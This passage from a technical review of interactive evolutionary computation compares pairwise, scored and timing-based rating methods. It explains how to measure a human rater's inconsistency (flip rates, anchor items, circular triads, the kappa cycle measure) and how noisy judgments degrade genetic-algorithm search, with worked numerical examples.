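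Watanabe, Yoshikawa and Furuhashi, in *A Study on Application of Fitness Inference Method to PC-IGA*, used a knockout tournament to adjust hearing aids. In their version, breeding takes place during the tournament. The winners of two matches become parents, and their offspring replace the two losers. Each further win brings more offspring, so the program needs no fitness scores. Nine people in their twenties with normal hearing tried it, listening through a filter that imitated severe hearing loss. They also tried an older program in which they scored 20 settings on a five-level scale, then compared each with its neighbour after the program sorted them.

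All nine participants found comparing pairs less of a burden than scoring within a single generation. Eight also preferred pairs for the whole session, including three who had needed more generations with them. The ninth had found a satisfactory setting in the first generation of the older program. This is good evidence that comparing pairs feels easier than scoring and then re-checking, but not that the answers were more accurate. Participants also complained that similar settings were hard to compare, that bad settings advanced when paired with other bad ones, and that comparing two clearly bad settings was pointless.

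Watanabe and colleagues then had a predictive model decide the matches that looked one-sided. With a simulated user, this cut the number of questions by 40%, but the model chose the wrong winner in 12.9% of the matches it decided.

### Comparing a candidate with its challenger

Differential evolution, another kind of evolutionary search, already works by comparing pairs. For each candidate, the program builds a challenger in two steps. It takes a base candidate and adds a scaled difference between two others:

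mutant = base + F × (p − q)

It then mixes the mutant's genes with those of the original candidate. The rater compares the original with this challenger, and the one the rater prefers stays in the population. This method requires no ranking, and a candidate goes through one comparison per generation instead of up to four. If the rater is right 90% of the time, a candidate that is better than its challenger has a 90% chance of surviving the generation.

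Takagi and Pallez tested the method with a simulated rater whose preferences had four overlapping peaks. With 16 candidates and three design parameters, it was significantly better than a genetic algorithm and two tournament versions after about 10 generations. With five, seven or ten parameters, this took about 40 generations. At 16 comparisons per generation, that means about 160 answers for the simple task and 640 for the harder ones, which is more than most people would give.

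The test also made the method look better than it is, because it used the best candidate in the population as the base. Pei and Takagi point out that a rater would have to compare all the candidates to find the best one, which defeats the purpose of asking about pairs. They suggest using the centre of the population instead, and report that this worked almost as well in simulation. They also propose having the rater pick the best of three or four candidates, so that each answer can carry up to 1.6 or 2 bits of information, respectively. Takagi and Pallez considered it obvious that comparing pairs would be less tiring, but nine years later Pei and Takagi wrote that they were still evaluating this with people.

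### Choice time and gaze

Some programs try to get more from a simple answer by recording how the rater gives it. Gong, Yao and Yuan (2009), in *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual Fitness not Assigned by Human*, showed eight outfits at a time and asked the user to mark each one satisfactory or unsatisfactory, starting with those that provoked the strongest reaction. An early "satisfactory" earns a high fitness and an early "unsatisfactory" a low one. If T is the time of the click, then

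- for a satisfactory outfit, α = (last satisfactory click − T) + (last unsatisfactory click − first unsatisfactory click)
- for an unsatisfactory outfit, α = T − first unsatisfactory click

The program divides α by the sum of the two groups' time spans and multiplies by 1,000. Suppose the user marks two outfits satisfactory after 2 and 6 seconds, and two others unsatisfactory after 9 and 15 seconds. The time spans are 4 and 6 seconds, so the satisfactory outfits get fitnesses of 1,000 and 600, and the unsatisfactory ones get 0 and 600. The barely satisfactory outfit ties with the barely unsatisfactory one, as Gong and colleagues intended.

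Users spent 1.6 seconds per outfit with this method, compared with 5.8 seconds when they gave each outfit an exact score and 5.7 when they gave a range. They found a satisfactory outfit within three minutes in all eight runs, but in none of the eight runs with exact scores. The study did not test the same two buttons without timing, so the time saved may come entirely from the simpler question.

Gong and colleagues warn that the method fails if the user marks outfits in an arbitrary order, such as from left to right. Pauses can also distort the fitness values, although they write that a break for coffee or a phone call does no harm as long as the order is right. If the user in the example takes a one-minute call before the second click, the order stays the same, but their formula lowers the second outfit's fitness from 600 to 86.

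Tracking a rater's gaze could remove even the need to click. *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC* (Pallez, Collard and colleagues, 2007) proposes calculating fitness as a weighted sum of how long a person looks at a candidate, how often they return to it and how wide their pupils are. The researchers had no eye tracker, so users searching for the brightest of eight colours moved a mouse to wherever they were looking. No colour appeared in the middle of the screen, because people tend to look there anyway. The mouse gave no pupil data, and the paper reports no quantitative results.

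The two methods make almost opposite assumptions. Gong and colleagues treat a slow decision as a sign of a weak reaction, while Pallez and colleagues treat long looking as a sign of quality. A puzzling design could cause both long looks and slow decisions without being good, so neither signal can replace explicit answers until someone has checked it against them.

### What to show beside the question

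The rater's task also depends on what else is on the screen. Todoroki and Takagi (2000), in *User Interface of an Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Speech Processing*, suspected that people lose their standard of comparison after hearing many similar sounds. They had 15 people evolve speech filters with and without a marked copy of the previous generation's best sound that they could replay. Of the 12 who had a view, 11 found the version with the marked sound easier and less tiring. Of the 11 who had a view on the results, nine thought this version converged better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

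In another test, Todoroki and Takagi presented one sound at a time instead of 20 buttons at once. Nine of the ten people who expressed a preference found this easier, and they also finished sooner. Todoroki and Takagi did not compare how well the two searches converged, but they caution that the scores may be less reliable because people no longer go back to adjust their first impressions.

Sorting candidates by predicted score worked better in simulation than with people. Ohsaki and Takagi (1998), in *Improvement of Presenting Interface by Predicting the Evaluation Order*, predicted the score of each new face from the scores of earlier faces, giving more weight to those with similar genes. In simulation, sorting raised the correlation between the display order and the true order from 0.43 to 0.56. With 16 people over five generations, the correlation was 0.49 with or without sorting, and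 people found the sorted display no easier to use. Many said they judged faces mainly by certain parts. Eyebrows and mouths affected the impression more than noses did, but the prediction weighted every feature equally. Some also found it easier to judge a very different face among similar ones than a row of near-identical faces in order.

Takagi reports another case with faces, in which a method that made the search converge faster in simulation did not significantly reduce fatigue in tests with people.

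### Which format to use

For pictures that fit on one screen, scores on five or seven levels are a sensible default with a genetic algorithm. Finer scales are worth the effort mainly when the optimiser is sensitive to rounding, as a particle swarm is, and even then the rater's error limits their benefit. Picking favourites suits early screens where most candidates are plainly wrong. Once many candidates share the top score, the program can sort them and let the rater make fine adjustments.

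For sounds and films, pairs are the better choice. A knockout tournament is enough if the program only needs a winner, but the program should not treat the losers' places as a ranking. Differential evolution makes better use of pairs if the designs have few parameters and the rater can answer well over a hundred questions. A "no difference" button is useful with either method, because raters who are forced to choose between two sounds they cannot tell apart will choose at random, and the program would record that choice as a preference.

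The best earlier candidate should remain available to the rater, particularly when the rater has to judge from memory. Recording response times takes no extra effort, but they should not affect fitness until a test with the same kind of rater shows that they predict what people choose when asked again.

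## Measuring a rater's inconsistency

The simplest way to measure a rater's mistakes is to ask some questions twice without telling the rater. Suppose a program repeats 50 comparisons and the rater gives the opposite answer on 9 of them. The flip rate is 18%, but the rater does not get 18% of answers wrong, because a flip can come from a mistake in either the first answer or the second.

### From flip rate to error rate

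Call an answer wrong if it goes against what the rater prefers at the time, and let e be the chance of a wrong answer. Two answers to the same question disagree if the first is wrong and the second right, or the other way round. Each case has a probability of e(1 − e), so the flip rate is

d = 2e(1 − e)

and therefore

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

A flip rate of 18% gives an error rate of 10%. (The equation has a second solution, 90%, which would describe a rater who nearly always picks the poster they like less.)

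The formula assumes that the rater's preference stays the same, that every pair is equally hard and that the two answers are independent. Real sessions break all three. If a rater never errs on half of the pairs and errs 20% of the time on the other half, the true average error rate is 10%, but the flip rate is 16%, from which the formula gives 8.8%. Uneven difficulty always pulls the estimate down.

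Memory lowers the estimated error rate further, because a rater who remembers the first answer usually repeats it, right or wrong. If raters repeat a remembered answer on half of the repeats, a true error rate of 10% produces a flip rate of only 9%, and the formula gives an error rate of 4.7%. In the beauty ratings described earlier, memory had far less effect when people rated many photographs before the repeat. A program should therefore leave several dozen judgments between a question and its repeat.

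A habit of picking the left-hand item when unsure makes a rater look consistent when the program repeats a pair in the same positions, but causes flips when it swaps them. Someone who always clicks on the left has a flip rate of 0% on unswapped repeats and 100% on swapped ones. The program should swap a random half of the repeats and compare the two rates. A clear gap between them is a sign of bias. A flip rate well above the 50% expected from pure guessing is another warning sign, and the formula has no solution for such a rate.

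A small number of repeats gives a very rough estimate of a rater's error rate. For example, four flips in 20 repeats give an estimate of 11%, but the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from 6% to 44%, which corresponds to error rates from 3% to 32%. Twenty repeats are enough to identify a rater who is close to guessing, but not to distinguish a careful rater from an average one.

### Short and long intervals

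Random error causes raters to flip their answers however long the program waits before repeating a question, but a change of taste causes more flips after a long wait than after a short one. Comparing the flip rates after short and long waits therefore separates random error from this kind of drift.

Suppose that the rater's true preference has reversed for a share q of the pairs by the time of the late repeat. For those pairs, the answers disagree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 1 − d. The flip rate over the long interval is

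d_long = d(1 − q) + (1 − d)q = d + q(1 − 2d)

so

q = (d_long − d) / (1 − 2d)

With a flip rate of 18% after a short interval and 34% after a long one, q is 0.16 / 0.64, so the rater has changed their mind about 25% of the pairs.

Fatigue can produce a similar pattern. If taste stays the same but the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the early and late answers disagree 26% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9). To rule this out, the program can also ask each late question twice. A tired rater would flip on 32% of these late repeats, while a rater whose taste has changed but who answers as carefully as before would still flip on 18%. Memory can also look like drift because it suppresses flips mainly at the short interval, which is another reason not to make that interval too short.

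### Anchor items

Pairwise comparisons cannot show that a rater has become stricter, because a shift in the scale affects both candidates and cancels out. Scores can show it if the program presents some earlier candidates again. Suppose a rater scores six posters on a seven-level scale in the first generation and again in the eighth, and gives these marks.

| Anchor item | First mark | Later mark | Change |
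|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| E | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| F | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The average change, −1 here, estimates the shift in the scale. The standard deviation of the changes is 0.63, so the error in one mark is about 0.63/√2, or 0.45. The standard error of the average change is 0.63/√6, or 0.26. The shift is almost four times as large as this, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

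A change of taste would instead raise some anchors and lower others, so the average change could stay near zero even as the individual changes became widely spread. Random error also spreads the changes, but by the same amount after short and long intervals. An experimenter can also check what the rising anchors have in common. If all the cheerful posters have risen and all the sombre ones have fallen, a change of taste is the more likely explanation.

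Most anchors should be posters that first scored near the middle of the scale, because a poster that first got the top mark cannot score higher later. Anchors should also appear among the current candidates, not on a separate screen. A rater who judges each poster against the others on the screen would score a separate screen of anchors the same way each time, which would hide any shift in their marks on other screens.

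### Circular triads

Contradictory answers to different questions are evidence of inconsistency, even if no question is repeated. For example, a rater might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Statisticians call this cycle a circular triad. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a test based on counting circular triads, and Iida notes that it is still used in sensory testing. The test requires an answer for every possible pair, without ties.

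There is no need to inspect each group of three. In any group without a contradiction, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item that wins a comparisons in total does this in a(a − 1)/2 groups. Adding up these numbers gives the consistent groups, and the rest are circular:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a(a − 1)/2

Seven posters make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Suppose a rater's answers give these totals:

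| Poster | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Groups in which it beats both others | 15 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 32, which leaves 3 circular triads. The largest possible number is (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number of items and (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number, which makes 14 for seven posters. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is

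ζ = 1 − T / T_max

or 1 − 3/14 = 0.79 in this case. A value of 1 means no contradictions, but guessing does not give 0. A guesser makes a quarter of the 35 groups circular on average, or 8.75, which gives a coefficient of 0.375. Of the 2,097,152 ways to answer the 21 questions, 68,880 contain three circular triads or fewer, so a guesser would do as well as this rater only about 3% of the time. The software manual page R Documentation's *circular {eba}* describes a function that returns all of these quantities. It warns that the usual approximate test may be incorrect with fewer than eight items, and offers simulation as an alternative.

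Rejecting the idea that a rater is guessing is a low bar. The count becomes more useful when it is converted to an error rate. Suppose that the true order is A, B, C and each answer is wrong with probability e. A cycle appears if only the answer on A and C is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The total probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

The expected share of circular triads is half the flip rate. A rater with a 10% error rate should produce circular triads in 9% of groups of three, or about three of the 35 groups that seven posters form.

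Each measure can therefore be used to check the other. If many groups are circular but the rater hardly ever flips on a repeat, the cycles are probably stable, for example because each pair draws attention to a different feature. Frequent flips with few cycles are common when mistakes mostly affect similar candidates, because confusing two neighbours in the ranking usually just swaps them and leaves a consistent order. If the rater errs 20% of the time on A versus B and on B versus C, but only 2% of the time on A versus C, about 5% of such groups are circular, compared with 11% for half the average flip rate. A low number of cycles late in a search, when most candidates are alike, is therefore weak evidence of good judgment.

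The location of the contradictions also matters. In the example, poster A beat everything and B beat everything except A, so all three cycles are among the other five posters. A program that breeds from the top two would choose A and B with or without those cycles.

*Taming the Judge* (2025) applies the same idea to AI models that compare other models' answers. It looks for cycles in their preferences and reports conflict rates that average 4.9% and reach 6.7%.

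### Cycles in an unfinished set of comparisons

An IEC program can rarely have a rater compare every pair of candidates, especially as new ones arrive each generation. Llorà, Alías and colleagues devised a consistency measure, κ (kappa), that works with whatever comparisons a search collects. The patent by Goldberg, Sastry and Llora (2011), *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, describes the steps.

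The program first draws a graph in which each candidate is a point and each answer is an arrow from the winner to the loser. If the rater answers that two candidates are equal, or that they can't decide between them, the program joins the two with a line that has no arrowhead.

The program then removes these ties and adds arrows in their place. If A and B are tied, anything that beats one now also beats the other, and anything that loses to one now also loses to the other.

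This treats "I can't decide" as "equally good", which can introduce a contradiction into consistent choices. Suppose a rater prefers B to X and X to A, but can't decide between A and B. The definite choices fit the order B, X, A. But because X beats A, the program adds an arrow from X to B, which contradicts the rater's choice of B over X. A program with separate buttons for "equal" and "can't decide" could copy arrows only for "equal".

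Next, the program follows the arrows from each candidate. If a path returns to a candidate already visited, it contains a cycle. The program cuts off any part of the path before the cycle and collects every candidate that belongs to a cycle. It then removes the oldest answer in each cycle so that the remaining answers can also train a model of the rater's preferences.

The program calculates κ by comparing the number of candidates in cycles with the total number in the graph. Each candidate has a weight of 1 unless the experimenter wants to emphasise some of them, and an overall scaling factor is also normally 1. A session without cycles has a κ of 1, and a lower value means that the rater's answers contradict one another.

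A simple measure with the same ingredients is the share of candidates that belong to no cycle:

share outside cycles = 1 − (candidates in cycles) / (all candidates)

Suppose eight posters compete in a knockout. A beats B, C beats D, E beats F and G beats H. A then beats C, E beats G, and A beats E in the final. These seven answers contain no cycles, so the share of answers outside cycles is 1. If the program later compares D with A and the rater picks D, three of the eight answers form a cycle through A, C and D, and the share falls to 5/8, or 0.63. If the program instead compares H with A and the rater picks H, four of the eight answers form a cycle through A, E, G and H, and the share falls to 0.5.

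In both cases, one answer caused the whole drop. The share reflects how many candidates a contradiction involves, not how many mistakes the rater made, and the number of candidates involved depends on how the program happened to connect them. The share also rises as the program adds new candidates, even if the old contradiction remains.

The first seven comparisons also could not have formed a cycle, whatever the rater answered. Every candidate in a cycle loses to another member, but a knockout eliminates each candidate that loses, so the member that survives longest cannot have lost to any of the others. Someone who clicks at random through a knockout therefore gets a perfect score. Cycles become possible only when the program brings earlier candidates back. If it puts four of the original posters and four new ones into a second knockout, the two knockouts will include 14 comparisons among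 12 posters. Connecting 12 posters without a loop takes 11 comparisons, so only three are left that can expose a contradiction.

Interpreting κ or the share outside cycles fairly requires a baseline for the same set of comparisons. The program can keep all the pairs, replace every answer with a coin toss, and recalculate the measure a thousand times. If the coin tosses average 0.9 and the rater scores 0.95, the high score is little evidence that the rater is consistent. The program can also simulate raters who have a fixed ranking and make 10% or 20% errors, to estimate which error rate best explains the real result.

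### Tuning a speech synthesiser

The best-known use of κ is in text-to-speech programs that build sentences by joining recorded fragments of a voice. The program chooses fragments by adding up weighted penalties, such as one for a jump in pitch where two fragments meet. Researchers let listeners evolve these weights.

In *Ajuste Subjetivo de Pesos para Selección de Unidades*, Alías, Llorà and colleagues describe an early trial in which three expert users tuned the weights for five sentences from a television documentary. The users heard two versions at a time, with the original recording for reference, and picked the better one. They reported difficulty keeping to the same criterion throughout. For some sentences, the versions became almost indistinguishable after several rounds, which made the test tedious without adding information.

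Goldberg and colleagues later applied κ to the logs of another experiment, which Alias, Llora and colleagues (2004) describe in *Perception-guided and phonetic clustering weight tuning based on diphone pairs*. Listeners, including novices, knowledgeable users and experts, used a simple interactive genetic algorithm to tune the weights for four Catalan phrases. Only one of the 15 runs, by an expert, remained consistent. On average, listeners contradicted themselves 2.83 times per run, first doing so around the 14th comparison.

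The researchers repeated the experiment with what they call an active algorithm. It fits a model to the listener's answers, uses the model to propose promising new candidates, and mixes them with earlier ones in the next set of comparisons. Only two of the 15 runs ended with a κ below 1, and even those two had a higher κ than the simple algorithm's average. Listeners also needed about half as many comparisons.

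| | Simple algorithm | Active algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended consistent | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Runs that ended inconsistent | 14 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Comparisons needed | Full number | About half |

The difference is far too large to be an accident of 15 runs, but it does not show that the active algorithm made people better judges. A run with half as many comparisons has fewer chances to produce a contradiction. The researchers also stopped the active runs when they saw ties and cycles increase, usually around the third generation, which is about when more contradictions would have appeared. The figures also describe only the end of each run. Goldberg and colleagues observe that listeners who contradicted themselves under the active algorithm often became consistent again, and they acknowledge that an accurate measure would average κ over the whole run.

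The two algorithms also presented different pairs. If the active one proposed candidates that were easier to tell apart, κ would rise without any change in the listener. A better test would mix the same hidden repeats into both versions, give each listener both versions in random order, and compare the flip rates after equal numbers of judgments.

Later work supports using the active algorithm to tune speech, which is a separate claim. *Efficient and reliable perceptual weight tuning for unit-selection text-to-speech synthesis* (Alías, Formiga and Llorá, 2011) reports more natural speech than earlier methods produced, in a proof of concept with a small set of recordings. In *Evolutionary process indicators for active IGAs applied to weight tuning*, Formiga, Alías and Llorà (2010) added further indicators of the search's progress to obtain more reliable weights, so they evidently did not consider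 κ sufficient on its own.

### Consistent but biased

A rater who always prefers the redder poster has a flip rate of 0% and a κ of 1, and produces no circular triads. These measures compare the rater's answers with one another, so they cannot detect an error that affects every answer the same way.

The early speech trial contained a likely example. Listeners rejected a version of a sentence if it had a small noise or a wrong sound in a single word. That judgment is sensible and repeatable, but Alías and colleagues point out that the fault could come from a badly labelled recording rather than the weights. The search would then penalise those weights every time.

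To detect a bias, an experimenter has to think of it first and then test for it with questions whose answers are known. A rater shown two identical posters side by side should pick each one half the time, so one who picks the left poster in 18 out of 20 such pairs prefers that side. A rater who is supposed to judge sound quality can compare two copies of a recording at different volumes, which shows whether loudness sways the choice.

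A cycle can also arise because the rater's taste changed during the session. If a rater chose A over B and B over C in the first ten minutes, then C over A an hour later, each answer may have matched the rater's taste at the time. A program should therefore store the time of each answer and count cycles that occur within a short part of the session separately from those that span all of it.

### A session of 200 judgments

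A search that uses pairs can use 60 of its 200 judgments to check the rater's consistency. The rater judges 20 pairs from the early part of the search three more times each, for a total of four judgments per pair.

| Judgments | What the program shows |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Practice pairs, which it leaves out of the analysis |
| 6–50 | 45 search comparisons, from which it picks 20 at random as check pairs |
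| 51–95 | The 20 check pairs again, among 25 new search comparisons |
| 96–110 | 15 search comparisons |
| 111–155 | The check pairs a third time, among 25 search comparisons |
| 156–200 | The check pairs a fourth time, among 25 search comparisons |

The program keeps the check pairs in roughly the same order, so that about 45 judgments separate the first answer from the second and the third from the fourth. It swaps left and right in a random half of the repeats. The analysis then has five steps:

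1. Compare the flip rates with and without swapped positions. If swapping makes a large difference, the rater favours one side, and the error rates from the next step will be unreliable.
2. Calculate an early error rate from the first and second answers, and a late one from the third and fourth.
3. Compare the first answers with the third, and the second with the fourth. With an early error rate of e₁ and a late one of e₂, unchanged taste should give a flip rate of e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁). A clearly higher rate points to a change of taste.
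4. Build a graph from one answer per pair, find the cycles, and compare the share outside them with coin tosses on the same pairs.
5. Look at the candidates in the cycles. Contradictions among the current favourites matter most, because these are the likely parents.

Suppose the rater reverses their choice on 4 of the 20 early repeats and 6 of the 20 late ones. The error rates are then 11% and 18%, but a difference of two reversals is no evidence of fatigue. If the rater's taste has not changed, about 10 of the 40 comparisons across the long interval should disagree. If 16 do, the rater may have changed their mind about roughly 30% of the pairs. There are too few pairs to be sure, but the result is a reason to ask the rater.

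The check pairs come from early in the search, when candidates still differ a lot, so the error rate on the last few screens is probably higher than these figures. An experimenter who cares most about the final choice should replace some of the early check pairs with repeated comparisons from late in the search.

If the rater gives scores instead, the checks can require fewer judgments. In a session of ten screens with 20 candidates each, the program can pick eight anchors from the first screen and place two on each screen from the third onward. Each anchor then returns once between screens three and six and once between screens seven and ten, which takes 16 judgments in total. The average change in the anchors' scores measures shifts in how the rater uses the scale. The spread of the changes gives an upper limit on the random error, because changes in taste also add to the spread.

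## What inconsistent judgments do to the search

A rater's error rate is not enough to predict how much worse the final design will be. Errors do little harm if the rater only misjudges candidates that are nearly equal, or if the program breeds from so many candidates that the errors cancel out. The damage is easiest to calculate for random error on Onemax, where a candidate is a string of bits and its true value is the number of ones.

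### One comparison

Suppose string A has δ more ones than string B. The rater's score for each string includes a separate, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ, so the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2σ. B comes out ahead whenever this difference outweighs the real gap, which has a probability of

P(reversal) = Φ(−δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. With a gap of 2 and an error of 2, the rater reverses the order 24% of the time. A gap of 4 lowers this to 8%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 36%.

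Multiplying the gap by the chance of a reversal gives the average loss per comparison. With an error of 2, this is 0.36 ones for a gap of 1, 0.48 for a gap of 2 and 0.31 for a gap of 4. Moderate gaps cause the largest average loss because raters misjudge closer pairs more often but each mistake loses less, and they seldom misjudge pairs with wide gaps.

### One generation

Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true values. For random strings of 100 bits, each bit adds a variance of ¼, so s is √25, or 5.

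If σ is also 5, half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences and half from error. On average, then, only half of a candidate's lead over the others is real. In general, the real share is s²/(s² + σ²). Suppose the program chooses parents whose scores are, on average, i standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²), so the parents' true lead is

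i√(s² + σ²) × s²/(s² + σ²) = i s × s/√(s² + σ²)

With a perfect rater, the parents' lead would be i s. Random error therefore multiplies one generation's progress by s/√(s² + σ²). On Onemax, the children keep the parents' lead on average because they take each bit from one parent or the other.

| Spread of true values | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 5 (random strings) | 98% | 93% | 71% |
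| s = 2 | 89% | 71% | 37% |
| s = 1 | 71% | 45% | 20% |

As the search proceeds, the candidates become more alike and s shrinks. With a rater error of 5, the search makes 71% of the progress that error-free ratings would allow on the first screen, but only 37% once s has fallen to 2, even though the rater is just as careful.

The same calculation works for people. If an experimenter uses first ratings to predict second ones, the slope should equal the real share, because only the real part of a lead carries over to the second rating. The square root of the slope is the fraction of its progress that a search would keep. Pombo and colleagues collected beauty ratings with slopes of 0.86 for varied photographs, 0.59 for sunsets and 0.45 for fashion shots, which correspond to keeping about 93%, 77% and 67% of progress. These figures are probably too high, because people can remember their first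 ratings when they give the second.

### Many generations

*Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* (Miller and Goldberg, 1995) models how this loss accumulates. It uses order statistics, which give the expected value of the highest of several random draws, to predict how strongly a tournament of a given size favours good candidates and how much noise weakens that preference. The model accurately predicted how fast a genetic algorithm converged on the Onemax problem across a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

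For tournaments between two candidates, i is 1/√π, or about 0.56. A large population that starts with an average of 50 ones gains 2.8 ones in the first generation with perfect judgments and 2.0 with an error of 5. When the average reaches m ones, the spread is √(m(100 − m)/100), which falls from 5 at the start to 3 at 90 ones. Repeating the calculation for each generation shows that the average reaches 90 ones after about 16 generations without error and about 26 with it. After 20 generations, the average is 95 without error and 84 with it.

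Yu, Goldberg and Sastry (2003), in *Optimal Sampling and Speed-Up for Genetic Algorithms on the Sampled OneMax Problem*, approximate the number of generations as proportional to √(s² + σ²), where s is the spread of true scores in the population and σ is the size of the error. They take s from the point where the average string has 75 ones, because the initial spread would be too large for most of the run. For an error of 5, this approximation predicts that the search will need 53% more generations than it would without error, close to the 55% from the longer calculation.

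### Population size

These calculations assume a large, well-mixed population. With a small one, the search can lose good genes altogether.

Even a perfect rater gives the program a noisy signal about each gene. A string with a 1 in the seventh position has, on average, one more 1 than a string with a 0 there, but the number of 1s in the other 99 positions varies with a standard deviation of about 5. When a perfect rater picks the better of two strings that differ in the seventh position, the winner has the 1 there only about 56% of the time. A rater with an error of 5 lowers this to 54%. Goldberg, Deb and Clark (1992), in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, call the variation from the other genes collateral noise. The rater's error adds to noise that the algorithm already has to cope with, which is one reason evolutionary search can seem tolerant of bad judgments.

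Their rule for choosing a population size N allows for both kinds of noise:

N = Γ(s² + σ²)

The coefficient Γ depends on the problem and on how reliably the search must succeed. Yu and colleagues use 8 for a 100-bit Onemax search that should end with an average of 99 ones. For a search that starts from random strings, the rule then gives 200 candidates with perfect judgments and 400 with an error of 5. A later rule treats the number of copies of a good gene as a gambler's stake, which rises and falls until the gene takes over the population or disappears. This rule uses the square root of the variance instead of the variance itself. With a coefficient of 9.4, it gives 47 candidates with perfect judgments and 66 with the same error of 5. Yu and colleagues think the first rule overestimates the number of candidates needed.

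An IEC screen of 20 candidates is too small by either rule. With so few candidates, according to Goldberg, Deb and Clark, the result depends largely on chance and on mutation repairing mistakes. An IEC search does not need to reach 99 ones out of 100, so it can manage with fewer candidates than either rule gives, but a screen of 20 leaves little margin for inconsistent ratings.

Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, point out that Miller and Goldberg's model effectively assumes an infinite population. They study a form of selection in which a candidate's chance of breeding is proportional to exp(βF), where F is its noisy score and β sets the strength of selection. In an infinite population, noise has no effect on this kind of selection, because overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly. In a finite one, noise makes the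 population improve less and lose its variety faster. If selection is weak, a population of

N = N₀ exp((βσ)²)

cancels the effect of the noise, where N₀ is the size that would be enough without it. With β at 0.1 and an error of 5, the population has to be 28% larger. But weak selection is slow, and an IEC session has few generations to spend.

Studies of other evolutionary algorithms also find that small populations suffer most. In simulations for *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026), heavy noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude, but the slowdown shrank quickly as the population grew. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) cites an explanation from earlier work that when the program has more candidates to choose from, the one it discards as the worst is more likely to actually be poor. *Already Moderate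 Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that on Onemax, an algorithm can withstand frequent errors without a substantial slowdown if its number of offspring is proportional to the logarithm of the string length. However, the errors in that proof are bits that flip before the program counts them, and a person's scores don't vary in that way.

### A simulated session of 20 picks

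Quiroz and colleagues simulated an inconsistent rater in a session of realistic length. The program kept a population of 100 strings, each with 100 bits, and showed the simulated rater nine of them at a time. The rater added a random error to the number of ones in each string and picked the highest total. The program then gave every string in the population a fitness of

fitness = 100 − (number of bits that differ from the pick)

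and bred from the fittest. Each run ended after 20 picks, and Quiroz and colleagues averaged 30 runs for every setting. They varied how many generations the program bred from each pick and how it chose the nine strings to show. The table gives the average number of ones in the best string on the last screen.

| Generations per pick | Strings shown | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
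| 1 | Nine fittest | 70.0 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| 1 | Nine at random | 65.9 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| 5 | Nine fittest | 76.3 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 60.4 |
| 5 | Nine at random | 77.2 | 75.3 | 72.2 | 64.8 |
| 20 | Nine fittest | 74.6 | 69.5 | 64.4 | 59.6 |
| 20 | Nine at random | 78.6 | 76.2 | 70.0 | 63.6 |

The best of nine random strings has about 57.4 ones, compared with an average of 50 for a single random string, so the search's gain should be measured from 57.4. With five generations per pick and a random display, a perfect rater adds 19.8 ones. Errors of 1, 2 and 5 leave 90%, 75% and 37% of this gain. If the program shows the nine fittest strings instead, the same errors leave 72%, 51% and 16%.

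These losses are much larger than those in a single generation from random strings, where errors of 1, 2 and 5 leave 98%, 93% and 71% of the progress. Over a session, the strings become more alike, so the rater confuses them more often. Each wrong pick also affects the fitness of all 100 strings.

The worst results came with an error of 5 and the nine fittest strings on display, where the runs ended with about 60 or 61 ones. The best of the 100 random strings that a run starts with has about 62.5 ones on average, so a perfect judge would have done better by picking the best string from the starting population.

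Quiroz and colleagues consider an error of 2 reasonable and an error of 5 quite large. Both seem plausible for people, given the beauty ratings. With random strings, an error of 2 gives a real share of 25/29, or 0.86, the same as the slope for varied photographs. An error of 5 gives 0.50, between the slopes for the sunsets and the fashion shots.

#### Reusing a pick

Breeding for several generations from one pick helps when the pick is good, because the population moves further towards it before the rater answers again. With perfect judgments and a random display, going from one generation per pick to five adds 11.3 ones to the result. The gain falls to 5.9 with an error of 2 and to 3.3 with an error of 5. When the display shows the nine fittest strings and the error is 5, the same change lowers the result by 0.7.

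Between picks, fitness measures only similarity to the last pick, so nothing corrects a bad pick. If the pick has 60 ones, the perfect string differs from it in 40 bits and gets a fitness of 60, while a string with 55 ones that differs from the pick in only 15 bits gets 85.

Longer breeding also makes the strings more alike, which makes the next pick less reliable. This may partly explain why going beyond five or ten generations per pick helps little even when judgments are perfect. When the nine fittest strings are on display, the result falls from 76.3 with five generations per pick to 74.6 with twenty.

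#### Showing only the fittest

With perfect judgments and one generation per pick, showing the nine fittest strings produces 70.0 ones, compared with 65.9 for showing nine chosen at random. With an error of 2, showing nine at random does better, with 66.3 ones to 63.8.

The fittest strings are those most like the last pick. If the rater picks the third-best string by mistake, a display of the fittest will next show strings similar to it, and the rater may have nothing better to choose. Showing random strings gives the rater a chance to correct the mistake. So does a third method that Quiroz and colleagues tried, which sorted the population into nine groups by their genes and showed one string from each. With five generations per pick and an error of 1, the display of the fittest lost 5.4 ones, the random display lost 1.9, and the grouped display lost 0.8.

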